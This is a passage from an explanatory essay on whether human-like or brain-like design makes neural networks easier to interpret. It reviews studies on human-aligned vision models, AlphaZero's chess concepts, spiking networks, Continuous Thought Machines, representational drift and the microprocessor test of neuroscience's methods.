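Broad judgments compare things from different categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine judgments distinguish similar things, such as two kinds of butterfly. Models that shared people's broad judgments were easier to read, but there was no sign that sharing their fine judgments or focusing on the same parts of a picture helped. Human-likeness is therefore too vague a design goal, as being "brain-like" was.

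Locality, the strongest predictor, is how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the measure is:

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

Locality is 0 if all the pixels are equally active and 1 if only one is active. In an image of 100 pixels, a feature that is equally active in 25 of them and absent from the rest scores (10 − 5) / 9, or 0.56. When a feature is concentrated, people can point at something definite and name it, such as a wheel, but when it is diffuse they have to guess what several regions have in common. Both the pointing score and the locality measure use heatmaps, which could account for some of the correlation between them. But locality also had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement, which depends only on what people wrote.

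Six models are very few for this kind of analysis. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate locality from broad similarity, because the same models may happen to have both. They report 33 correlations between a property and a measure of readability, and one or two in 33 would typically pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The correlation between locality and plausibility is strong enough to stay significant after correcting for this, but the correlations for broad similarity are not.

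The paper also labels the figure of 0.84 a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, but the published scores give 0.84 as a Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation is 0.77, below the roughly 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six models. For broad similarity and agreement, the paper reports a correlation of 0.85, but the published scores give about 0.58. The idea that shared categories make features readable is plausible, but these data offer only suggestive support for it.

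Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but make little sense to people. That would match the fall at the end of Olah's curve. But people might also be unable to describe a feature because it is muddled, as in the curve's earlier dip, and the experiment does not distinguish the two explanations. Classification accuracy did not significantly predict readability.

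### Tuning a model on human judgments

A better test of cause and effect is to make one model more human-like and see whether people find it easier to read. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, did this with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had tuned on NIGHTS, a collection of people's judgments about sets of three images. The tuning adjusts the network so that images people judge to be similar have similar activations. A total of 119 people then did the pointing task:

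| Model | Pointing | Match with NIGHTS judgments | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 after tuning | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77.0% |

The tuned model was significantly easier to read than the other two. This is the best evidence so far that human-likeness can make a model easier to read, because the tuned and untuned versions started from the same network.

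The result is also puzzling because NIGHTS contains fine judgments, and matching those did not improve readability across the six models. Locality may explain the discrepancy. After tuning, features were concentrated in smaller areas, depended less on context, and looked less rich. People may have found them easier to locate because they were simpler and more compact, rather than because they were more human-like. Tuning DINOv2 to have compact features without any human data would help test this explanation.

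Tuning also reduced classification accuracy by seven percentage points. The tuned model's pointing score was 86.8, almost the same as the 86.0 that ViT-B scored in the larger study after ordinary training on labelled photographs. Those labels are human judgments too, since people decided which photographs showed mud turtles and which showed traffic lights.

### Teaching a model broad categories

If broad categories are what matter, a more promising method is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, designed to teach them. It starts from THINGS, in which people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. There are too few of these judgments to retrain a large model directly, so the method uses them to make a teacher:

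1. The researchers take the activations x from an existing image model and learn a transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that makes similarities between images match people's choices and how uncertain those choices were.
2. They use the transformed activations to sort a large collection of photographs into clusters. They then draw sets of three, with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, the teacher gives a probability that each pair is the most similar one.
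4. They tune a second model, the student, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their original values.

Suppose the teacher sees a lizard, a snake and a fern, and gives probabilities of 0.80 for lizard and snake, 0.15 for lizard and fern, and 0.05 for snake and fern. The student has paid too much attention to the colour green and gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The student's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists:

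0.80 ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.54

Training reduces this number by moving the lizard closer to the snake and away from the fern. Muttenthaler and colleagues report a real case in ViT-B, which originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After tuning, lizards were closer to other animals.

The method worked well on Levels, a new set of judgments from 473 people. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the untuned models chose the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases. After tuning, they did so in 66% to 69%. Individual participants agreed with the majority 62% of the time. The tuned models also did better in 32 of 40 tests in which they had to classify images after seeing one example of each class, so making a model more human-like in this way need not reduce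 its accuracy.

Muttenthaler and colleagues hope that AligNet will lead to more interpretable systems, but they do not measure interpretability. Colin, Oliver and Serre point out that researchers doing this kind of work usually take better prediction of human judgments as a sign that people will understand a model's features, without testing this with people. The tuned models are public, so another group could run the pointing and describing tasks on them.

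Both kinds of tuning change only the strengths of a network's connections, not its units or wiring, so neither adds a brain-like mechanism. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgments, while its training data and objective mattered much more. But more lifelike data may not be enough. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on Ecoset, a set of images chosen to reflect what people encounter in everyday life, matched human judgments poorly.

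### Concepts that people do not have yet

The strongest objection to relying on human concepts is that a very capable system may need different ones. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the defender of interpretability research criticises colleagues for assuming that networks contain human concepts. He suggests they may instead find unknown algorithms for processing language, which he compares to the fast Fourier transform, a method of calculation that someone had to invent. Researchers could prove they understood such an algorithm by writing an ordinary program that did the same job.

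Game-playing programs are a good place to look for such discoveries, because they are far better than people at games that people have studied for centuries. Olah guessed that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could learn them with effort. Filan noted in his review that players had learned a lot from the moves of Go programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about the game by looking inside one.

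In 2023 Lisa Schut, Been Kim and others, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried this with AlphaZero, a related program that had taught itself chess. They looked for directions in the network's activations that distinguished the line of play it preferred from worse ones. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for a better and a worse line, a concept is a list of weights v, mostly zeros, for which v · z⁺ is larger than v · z⁻ in many positions. They then filtered the candidates twice:

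- Novelty: they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games.
- Teachability: they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept if this version then played better in other positions of the same kind.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve a set of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then attempted new ones, on which all four did better. People can therefore sometimes understand concepts that go beyond existing human knowledge, which at least partly justifies Olah's hope.

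The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The teachability filter also removed concepts that the weaker program could not learn, so the study does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn. And the students were among the best chess players in the world, learning from positions whose solutions a program could check, advantages that an auditor trying to understand an unfamiliar concept in a language model would not have.

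## Brain-like features that make a network harder to read

An AI system may be easier to read if its concepts match people's, but some more literal resemblances to a brain probably make it harder to read. Biological neurons signal with spikes, keep changing throughout an animal's life, and store what the animal has learned in tissue that nobody can copy. Imitating these features in an AI system may make the data an analyst needs harder to collect or to understand.

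### Same spikes, different message

Since all spikes are alike, a spiking neuron's message has to be in how many it sends or in when it sends them. The commonly used leaky integrate-and-fire model adds up incoming spikes while the total drains away:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + I

Here u is the neuron's voltage, u_rest is its resting level, I is the input, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets.

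Suppose each incoming spike raises a neuron's voltage by 0.6, the voltage decays toward rest with a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches 1 above rest. If two spikes arrive 2 milliseconds apart, 0.49 of the first is left when the second arrives, so the voltage reaches 1.09 and the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, only 0.22 is left, so the voltage reaches 0.82 and the neuron does not fire. An analyst who only counts incoming spikes would count two in both cases and could not tell which one makes the neuron fire.

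Trained networks use differences in spike timing. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) trimmed spoken digits encoded as spikes until each input neuron fired equally often in every recording. A model given only the spike counts scored 5%, which is chance. A spiking network scored 23%, or 48% if it could also learn how long to delay each signal.

The researchers then shifted each neuron's whole output by a large random amount of time, which preserved the intervals between its own spikes. Accuracy fell to the level of a model that uses only spike counts. Shifting every spike separately reduced accuracy less. The networks therefore seem to have relied mainly on when neurons fired relative to one another, which an analyst would miss by studying neurons one at a time.

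Moving a single spike can be enough to change a spiking network's answer. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, took 100 recordings of spoken commands and tried every way of moving one input count by 5 milliseconds, 725,070 changes in all. The network had classified 84 of the recordings correctly, and for 13 of these at least one change made the answer wrong. This did not show in the average accuracy, which rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because other changes corrected mistakes. Small, well-chosen changes can fool ordinary networks too, but here an analyst could not detect the change from the total spike counts.

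### The case for synchronous matrices

The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that there may be no more readable alternative to the huge tables of weights in modern AI. It responds to some writers on AI safety who complain about these "giant inscrutable matrices" and want researchers to look for something easier to read. According to the essay, general intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple connected units, and synchronous matrix operations are the easiest known version of this to interpret. It attributes most of the remaining difficulty to the subject matter the network has learned.

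In a simple synchronous network, all the units in a layer update together, so an analyst can pause the network between two layers, and the activations at that point contain everything the later layers will receive. A network of independently firing neurons has no such point, because some signals are always still on their way and each neuron holds some voltage left over from earlier ones. The order in which spikes arrive can also matter, and ten spikes can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders.

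The essay offers this as a judgement and doesn't measure it. The claim is convincing for a brain, but less so for most spiking networks in AI research, which run on ordinary computers in fixed time steps. Dikmen's classifier used up to 200 steps per recording, and an analyst could pause it after any step and read every voltage. The remaining difficulty is that the analyst has up to 200 snapshots to understand instead of one. Ordinary recurrent networks and liquid networks have the same problem.

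### Explaining a spiking network

*Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) introduced the first heatmap method for deep spiking networks. The method, Spike Activation Map (SAM), highlights the parts of an image that produce spikes in quick succession, because closely spaced spikes are more likely to make the next neuron fire. It makes a separate map for each time step. Many explanation methods for ordinary networks use gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity affects another. An all-or-nothing spike has no useful gradient, so SAM avoids them.

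Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) knew of only two major earlier works on the problem, one of them SAM, when they wrote *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*. Their method, Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA), combines spike times with the network's weights and the voltages of its output neurons. One version also gives the absence of spikes a small negative score, because a neuron's voltage leaks away while no spikes arrive.

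They tested the methods on an artificial task with two sensors and on data from sensors in two people's homes, from which networks had to infer activities such as having breakfast. They deleted the parts of the input that each explanation ranked highest and measured how well the network still performed. A correct explanation should make performance collapse, so lower scores are better:

| Method | Artificial task: shallowest, middle, deepest network | Home sensors: shallowest, middle, deepest network |
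|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.63, 0.76, 0.82 | 0.33, 0.66, 0.38 |
| TSA, spikes only | 0.40, 0.81, 0.81 | 0.09, 0.63, 0.51 |
| TSA, spikes and silence | 0.12, 0.43, 0.52 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.15 |

Including silence helped in every case. This was likely in the artificial task, where the right answer depended on which sensors were inactive, but it was also true for the homes. An analyst therefore has to consider when neurons did not spike as well as when they did.

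The explanations were less accurate for the deeper networks, although none had more than 100 hidden neurons. In these networks, a sensor's scores tended to alternate between positive and negative, possibly because the method multiplies many small numbers with different signs. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people.

Newer methods are also at an early stage. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) introduces one that does not require users to choose a "blank" input for comparison, a choice that can change the heatmap. Its tests cover only compact models that classify small images. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) proposes studying groups of neurons with correlated activity, because most existing methods focus on single neurons or whole layers. Studying groups seems better suited to networks that rely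 on relative timing.

Dikmen used a more direct method, copying internal activity from the network's run on the original recording into its run on the altered one to see whether the original answer returned. Researchers use the same method on ordinary networks. It works here because the spiking network is simulated, so an experimenter can overwrite any part of its state.

### The Continuous Thought Machine

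The AI company Sakana AI makes the opposite case, that neural timing can help people understand a network. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, describe a network that works on a problem over a series of internal steps, called ticks. Every neuron has its own small network, which reads the neuron's recent inputs and computes its next activity. The machine bases its answers on how neurons' activities match over time. Leaving out an optional discount for older ticks, the synchronisation of neurons i and j is:

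S_ij = Σ z_i(t) z_j(t)

The sum runs over the ticks so far, and z_i(t) is the activity of neuron i at tick t. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both have activities of 1, 0, 1, 0 over four ticks, while neuron 3 has 0, 1, 0, 1. All three have the same total activity, but S is 2 for neurons 1 and 2 and 0 for neurons 1 and 3. The machine uses some of these S values to choose where to look next and what to answer.

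Darlow and colleagues say this process "lends itself to greater interpretability", citing the machine's methodical approach to mazes and parity. In the mazes, the machine's attention moved along the route and continued past the 100 steps it had been trained to report. In the parity task, the machine was given a row of 64 values, each 1 or −1, and had to work out at each position whether the product so far was positive or negative. One version of the machine attended to the row from beginning to end, and another with fewer ticks did so in reverse.

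An observer can see from this that the two versions use different strategies. But the observer learns this from attention maps, which ordinary transformers also have, rather than from the timing of the neurons. Darlow and colleagues do not report testing whether people could use the maps to predict the machine's answers.

Such maps can also give the false impression that the machine is searching each photograph for evidence. When it classified photographs, its attention moved smoothly around each one, sometimes settling on a feature such as a nose, while its certainty rose. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) replaced the signals that direct attention with those from a different photograph, and accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 67.5%. When the machine kept using its first signal throughout, accuracy fell to 48.0%. The movement of attention therefore mattered, but it followed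 much the same schedule for every photograph.

The growing certainty was misleading too. The growth disappeared when Hannagan held the overall size of the output scores constant, so it came largely from the scores growing as synchronisation accumulated. In another test, Hannagan froze the neurons after the fourth tick but let synchronisation keep accumulating. The machine's certainty ended up higher than usual, but its accuracy at the last tick fell from 73% to 28%.

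Even the order of the states mattered little in this version. Only 3 of the 8,196 neuron pairs behind its answers had learned a meaningful discount for older ticks, and accumulating the same states in random order left the final accuracy at 72%. Much of the recognition also happened before the first tick, in an ordinary image network. A simple classifier using only the average of that network's features picked the right class out of 50 in 75% of cases, compared with about 86% at best from the machine's neurons.

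Hannagan studied one trained model on one kind of task, so the attention maps for mazes may be more faithful. Hannagan also thinks the predictable attention helps explainability, because one description covers nearly every photograph. But finding that description required experiments on a published model, and watching its attention would not have been enough.

### Explanations that expire

A brain keeps changing even when its owner's behaviour does not. Neuroscientists call the gradual change in what neurons respond to representational drift. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked around a figure-of-eight maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. They compared the pattern of activity at each place in the maze between sessions. The average correlation was 0.466 for neighbouring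 sessions and 0.117 for the sessions furthest apart. The decline roughly followed this curve, where n is the number of sessions between the two recordings:

correlation = 0.505 × e^(−n/9.5)

At this rate, the similarity halves about every 6.6 sessions, or 23 days. An analyst who labelled a neuron "left-hand reward" in the first week might find the label wrong by the sixth week.

Other studies found that such changes make decoders less accurate. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that a classifier identified smells from awake mice's neurons with 52% accuracy on data from the same period as its training data, but 33%, still well above chance, on data from four weeks earlier or later. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* found that models predicted people's responses to pictures less accurately when more scanning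 sessions separated the data they were fitted to from the data they were tested on.

Some of this drift may not be a change in the neural code. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how animals look at images. Peters and colleagues found that adjusting for the mice's position, speed, acceleration and force slowed the estimated drift only slightly, but they did not adjust for where the mice were looking.

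Continued learning may not be the cause of drift either. Simulations in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* produced similar drift by changing only how easily neurons fire. An AI system could therefore keep learning without brain-like drift, or it could drift because its builders copied some other feature of neurons.

Drift may also preserve structure that an analyst can read. Peters and colleagues found that it preserved the relationships between the activity patterns for different places, as a rotation would. Suppose two neurons' activities, relative to their averages, are (1, 0) at one place and (0, 1) at another. After a rotation they might be (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each neuron's activity now differs from its average at both places, but the two patterns are as far apart as before. Neurons that exchanged roles would preserve these relationships too, so a code with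 one variable per neuron could drift without becoming mixed.

Labels can also become false in an AI system that keeps learning, as the "player" label in AXIOM did after the colours changed. If a model's weights are fixed, last month's explanation of it still applies. Developers of a learning system would have to repeat their checks, but they could save a copy every day, run all the copies on the same inputs and see which neurons had changed. They could also pause learning during an audit, which neuroscientists cannot do with a mouse.

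### Access and understanding

Saving a copy is easy only if the weights are digital. Some engineers want to build networks from physical devices that behave like neurons, because such hardware can use much less energy. In an analogue device, a weight might be an electrical resistance instead of a number in a file. An analyst would have to measure it, with some error. A second device set to the same values might also behave slightly differently. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* warns that merely reading the strength of a connection could be a massive undertaking in hardware modelled closely on neurons.

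Neuroscientists already work under such conditions. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists six advantages of studying artificial networks instead of brains. Most of them survive if a brain-like network runs as a simulation on a digital computer, but analogue hardware puts more of them at risk:

| Advantage | Brain-like network in simulation | Weights in an analogue device |
|---|---|---|
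| Recording every neuron's response to any input | Kept, with a value for every time step | Depends on what the device can measure |
| Reading every weight | Kept | Requires physical measurement |
| Having many neurons that share the same weights | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Creating an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron | Harder with spikes | Harder with spikes |
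| Switching neurons off or editing connections | Kept | Depends on the device |
| Studying exactly the same network as other researchers | Kept | Limited to approximate copies |

Even digital copies can occasionally give different results. When Dikmen reran 25,820 of the altered recordings on a different type of processor, about 26 received a different label. That is a minor problem compared with studying a different animal each time. Olah and his colleagues could all examine the same car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 and build on one another's findings.

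Most of the advantages that a simulation keeps give researchers access to the network, but access doesn't guarantee understanding. Neuroscience's methods can fail even when researchers can record a system completely. Two of the other advantages affect understanding more directly, and a brain-like design can lose them even in simulation.

Spikes make it harder to create an input that reveals what a neuron responds to. Researchers usually start from random noise and use gradients to adjust it until the neuron responds strongly, which helps separate what drives the neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it. With spikes, they have to substitute an artificial, smoother gradient, which can be a poor guide. Dikmen used such gradients to rank the possible changes to the correctly classified recordings, and had to check 73% of the changes to find all 13 vulnerable recordings.

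Weight sharing makes an ordinary image network easier to read. The network uses the same edge detector at every position in a picture, so someone who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimates that early vision in InceptionV1 involves only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. The Continuous Thought Machine instead gives every neuron its own small network. The version that classifies photographs therefore has 4,096 separate rules for turning inputs into activity, whereas an ordinary network typically uses the same simple function for every neuron in a layer.

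## The microprocessor test of neuroscience's methods

Most advantages on Olah's list are forms of access to a network's internals. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much complete access helps researchers understand a system. They applied neuroscience's standard methods to a computer chip that engineers already understand, so they could check every result against the design. Because the data came from a simulation and had no noise or gaps, poor recordings could not explain a failure.

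The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered early computers such as the Apple I. Hobbyists had removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The simulation built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds each, and treated them as neuroscientists would treat an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play and had no working controls, so they mostly studied the games starting up.

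Electrical engineering students learn to understand such a chip as a hierarchy. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in its registers (small internal stores). Its arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead towards this description.

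### Mapping the chip and breaking it

They first analyzed the wiring with an algorithm they had developed for maps of neurons. It sorted the transistors around three of the registers into types, based on their connections and the distances between them. One type held values between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others mostly worked as inverters, which turn "on" into "off" and "off" into "on", and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip.

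These groups reflect real differences in the circuit, but they don't reveal that the chip follows instructions. They could also mislead someone into thinking the chip has several kinds of transistor, when physically it has one. The wiring map was still essential because the simulation depends on it. Jonas and Kording therefore had a model that reproduced everything the chip did, but analyzing the chip's wiring left them far from an explanation.

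Next came lesions, in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

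A microprocessor's transistors carry out general operations, such as addition, that any program can use, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because its failure stops only that game. Suppose a faulty transistor makes the adder lose the carry from the lowest digit. In binary, 5 + 2 is 0101 + 0010, which involves no carry, so the chip still gets 7. But 5 + 3 is 0101 + 0011, and the chip now gets 6 instead of 8. A game that adds 5 and 2 while starting up will run, and one that adds 5 and 3 may crash. The transistor isn't specific to either game, and its effect on these two is a poor guide to its effect on a third.

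The result for the 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference is just as easy to misread, because some of them may serve operations that none of the three games used before its first frame.

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, had already mocked this style of research in cell biology. He imagines biologists trying to find out why an old radio is broken. They buy many working radios of the same kind, shoot them with metal particles and study the ones that stop playing. One researcher discovers that the music stops without a long, extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. A student then finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and names that the Really Important Component. They argue until someone finds the switch that determines which object a radio needs.

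Each discovery is correct, but together they don't explain how a radio turns radio waves into sound. Lazebnik tests the biologists' understanding by asking whether they could repair the radio. They could replace a component that looks burnt, but they would probably fail if several components were out of tune, because they couldn't see the fault in the parts or their connections.

### Recording from the transistors

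Jonas and Kording also treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and looked for tuning, the relationship between a neuron's firing and something in the world. They compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and their plots looked like those of neurons in the visual system. The researchers knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because brightness and the chip's activity both vary between stages of a game. Plots of single cells in the worm-inspired driving network have the same weakness, since they can show tuning to something the cell has no direct role in.

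They then studied how transistors spike as a group, using 64 with roughly average spike rates. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent predicted very poorly how many would spike together. Transistors can depend strongly on one another as a group even when the correlations between pairs are weak. If two transistors switch at random and a third is on only when exactly one of them is on, every pair looks independent, yet any two determine the third. Neuroscientists have found similar statistics in recordings from neurons and often hope to learn from them how neurons interact. The chip produced these statistics with very simple interactions, so the statistics reveal little about the computation.

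Electrodes often pick up the combined activity of many nearby neurons, called a local field potential. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching within regions of the chip and smoothed it over time. The resulting signals looked much like those from a brain. Different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency in roughly the pattern that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

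### Looking for influence and for hidden variables

Granger causality is a method for inferring which signals influence which. It asks whether the past of signal X improves predictions of signal Y beyond what Y's own past allows. A standard measure is:

G(X → Y) = ln (error variance without X / error variance with X)

If adding X's past halves the variance of the prediction errors, G is ln 2, or about 0.69, and if it doesn't help, G is 0. A positive value shows that X's past helps predict Y, but X may only share a cause with Y. Jonas and Kording used a version that accounts for the other recorded regions, though a shared cause outside those regions could still make G positive.

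The method correctly identified that the instruction decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of arithmetic. But it also wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. These errors occurred even though Jonas and Kording had placed their recording regions over functional units they knew from the design, an advantage a neuroscientist would lack.

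Finally, the researchers analysed all 3,510 transistors at once, using nonnegative matrix factorisation to summarise their activity as a mixture of six patterns. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

This was probably the most successful analysis, because it found variables the chip really uses. But the researchers could name the patterns only because they had the list of known signals, and they chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. Knowing that a chip has a clock and uses memory also falls far short of explaining how it adds two numbers.

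### What the methods missed

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods "reveal interesting structure in the data" but do not meaningfully describe the chip's hierarchy of information processing. The results would not lead a reader to the registers that hold numbers, the gates that combine them or the instructions that determine the next operation. The conclusion covers standard methods used in what they call a naïve way. They claim only that neuroscientists would not understand a chip with their current approaches, not that neuroscientists never could.

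Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked when they judged the results. They do not report asking a team that had never seen the design to work out how the chip operates from the recordings. Such a team might have combined clues from several methods, for example by using the clock signal to divide the activity into steps and then looking for repeated sequences. It would also have been easier to mislead, because it would not have known in advance that the tuning to brightness was spurious.

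### Whether a chip is a fair substitute for a brain

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop where Jonas presented it said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain has backup circuits, changes its own connections as it learns and has no software separate from its hardware. It also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed what many thoughtful researchers already believed.

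Jonas and Kording accept that one should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor instead of hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can manipulate any part of it. They see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

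That reply is persuasive about noise and size, but less so about brittleness. Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that a damaged chip tends either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain is more likely to alter behaviour subtly. A subtle change can be more informative. If losing a transistor made every jump in Donkey Kong slightly too short, researchers would have a clue about the calculation that transistor is involved in, whereas they learn almost nothing from a blank screen.

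Another objection is that the games were a poor choice of behaviour, since starting any of them uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They left out that test partly because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one function of its brain. People who study AI systems can more easily choose inputs that isolate one function, as Nainani did with an 8 and a 3.

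Benster also suggests experiments that the study left out. Researchers could discover the logic gates by controlling the inputs to a single transistor, then to a few, and then do the same with larger circuits. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so trying all eight combinations would give its complete truth table. Combined with the wiring map, the results might lead to the hierarchy that engineers use. The difficulty is choosing which transistors to test together, because testing only part of an adder would produce a table that made little sense. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether a brain divides into such modules.

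Better hypotheses would help. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. But the number of possible theories of the brain is enormous, and they doubt that guessing and testing will succeed unless the brain turns out to be fairly simple.

### A later attempt on the same chip

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same chip to train a neural network to recognise when one transistor influences another. They first disturbed each transistor that behaved differently from the rest and recorded which others changed almost immediately. They used the results as the correct answers for training. The network then had to judge pairs of transistors using only recordings made without disturbing the chip.

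Influences are rare. In one period, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had one. Wang and Kording therefore used average precision, which measures how many of the pairs a method flags are real as it flags more and more of them. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would have scored about 0.01 in that period. The tests used transistors that had not appeared in training:

| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
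|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The network had trained only on Donkey Kong, so it had learned something about the chip that carried over to other games. This supports the reply that the older methods were part of the problem. However, the network needed thousands of correct answers from experiments on other transistors in the same chip, and it produces a list of links between pairs of transistors. Someone would still have to work out that a particular set of links forms an adder.

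The experiments also showed why a wiring map is not enough. Disturbing transistor 452 affected few or almost no other transistors at two moments, but a large part of the chip at a later one. The effect varied because the chip was in a different state each time, even though its wiring was the same.

### The designers' documents

People can understand the 6502 because its designers divided it into parts with separate functions and recorded what each one does. In their preprint, Jonas and Kording (2016) write that they know the chip's modules are meaningful "because the designers told us so". Lazebnik makes a similar point about radios. An engineer can read an unfamiliar circuit diagram because it uses standard symbols and gives the value of each component, such as a capacitor's capacitance. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken partly because its diagram was lost.

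*Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (Coward, 2024) examines what makes such documents useful. Nobody can think about trillions of transistors at once, so engineers use several levels of description, with less detail at the higher ones. They can translate between levels because every level describes the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. Coward argues that natural selection has also organised brains into modules, and proposes that their two kinds of process are instead detecting conditions and recommending behaviours. If this is right, neuroscientists could build a similar hierarchy for the brain, but they would have to discover and check the translations between levels, which a chip's designers already have.

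An AI system explained by its design is like the chip with its documents. The door robot's tables and AXIOM's fixed matrices are readable because people decided what they would mean. A trained network is more like the chip without its documents, even if its parts are brain-like. Training sets the connection strengths without recording what they are for, and complete access to the strengths doesn't supply that information.

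### Whether trained networks are easier to probe than chips

A network without documentation could still be easier to study than a chip. The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that Jonas and Kording's comparison fails because engineers deliberately isolate a computer's levels from one another. Transistor designers do not need to know about video games, and the same game can run on different hardware. There is therefore no reason to expect a single transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game.

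Unlike microprocessors, brains and neural networks change gradually through learning, which can improve the behaviour of the whole only by adjusting the connections between the parts. The essay suggests that this ties their internal activity more closely to things in the world. No transistor in the 6502 stands for Donkey Kong, but the essay cites the "Jennifer Aniston neurons" that researchers have found in human brains, and the many interpretable units and steerable features in language models.

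Jonas and Kording had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from gradual learning. In 2017 they described complex neural networks as still completely opaque, and suggested that the brain might be hard to understand if it learns in a similar way. Research since then favours the essay, at least for single neurons. Cammarata's finding that most neurons in a language model have one main job has no counterpart for transistors and games. The essay's explanation is still a conjecture, and its author presents it as one. The essay also distinguishes finding variables that can be tracked and steered from explaining an outcome as fully as one can explain how a key starts an engine. Researchers can do the first in both brains and language models, but cannot yet do the second in either.

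If the conjecture is correct, it gives little support to builders of brain-inspired AI, because the helpful property would be gradual learning, which ordinary networks already have.

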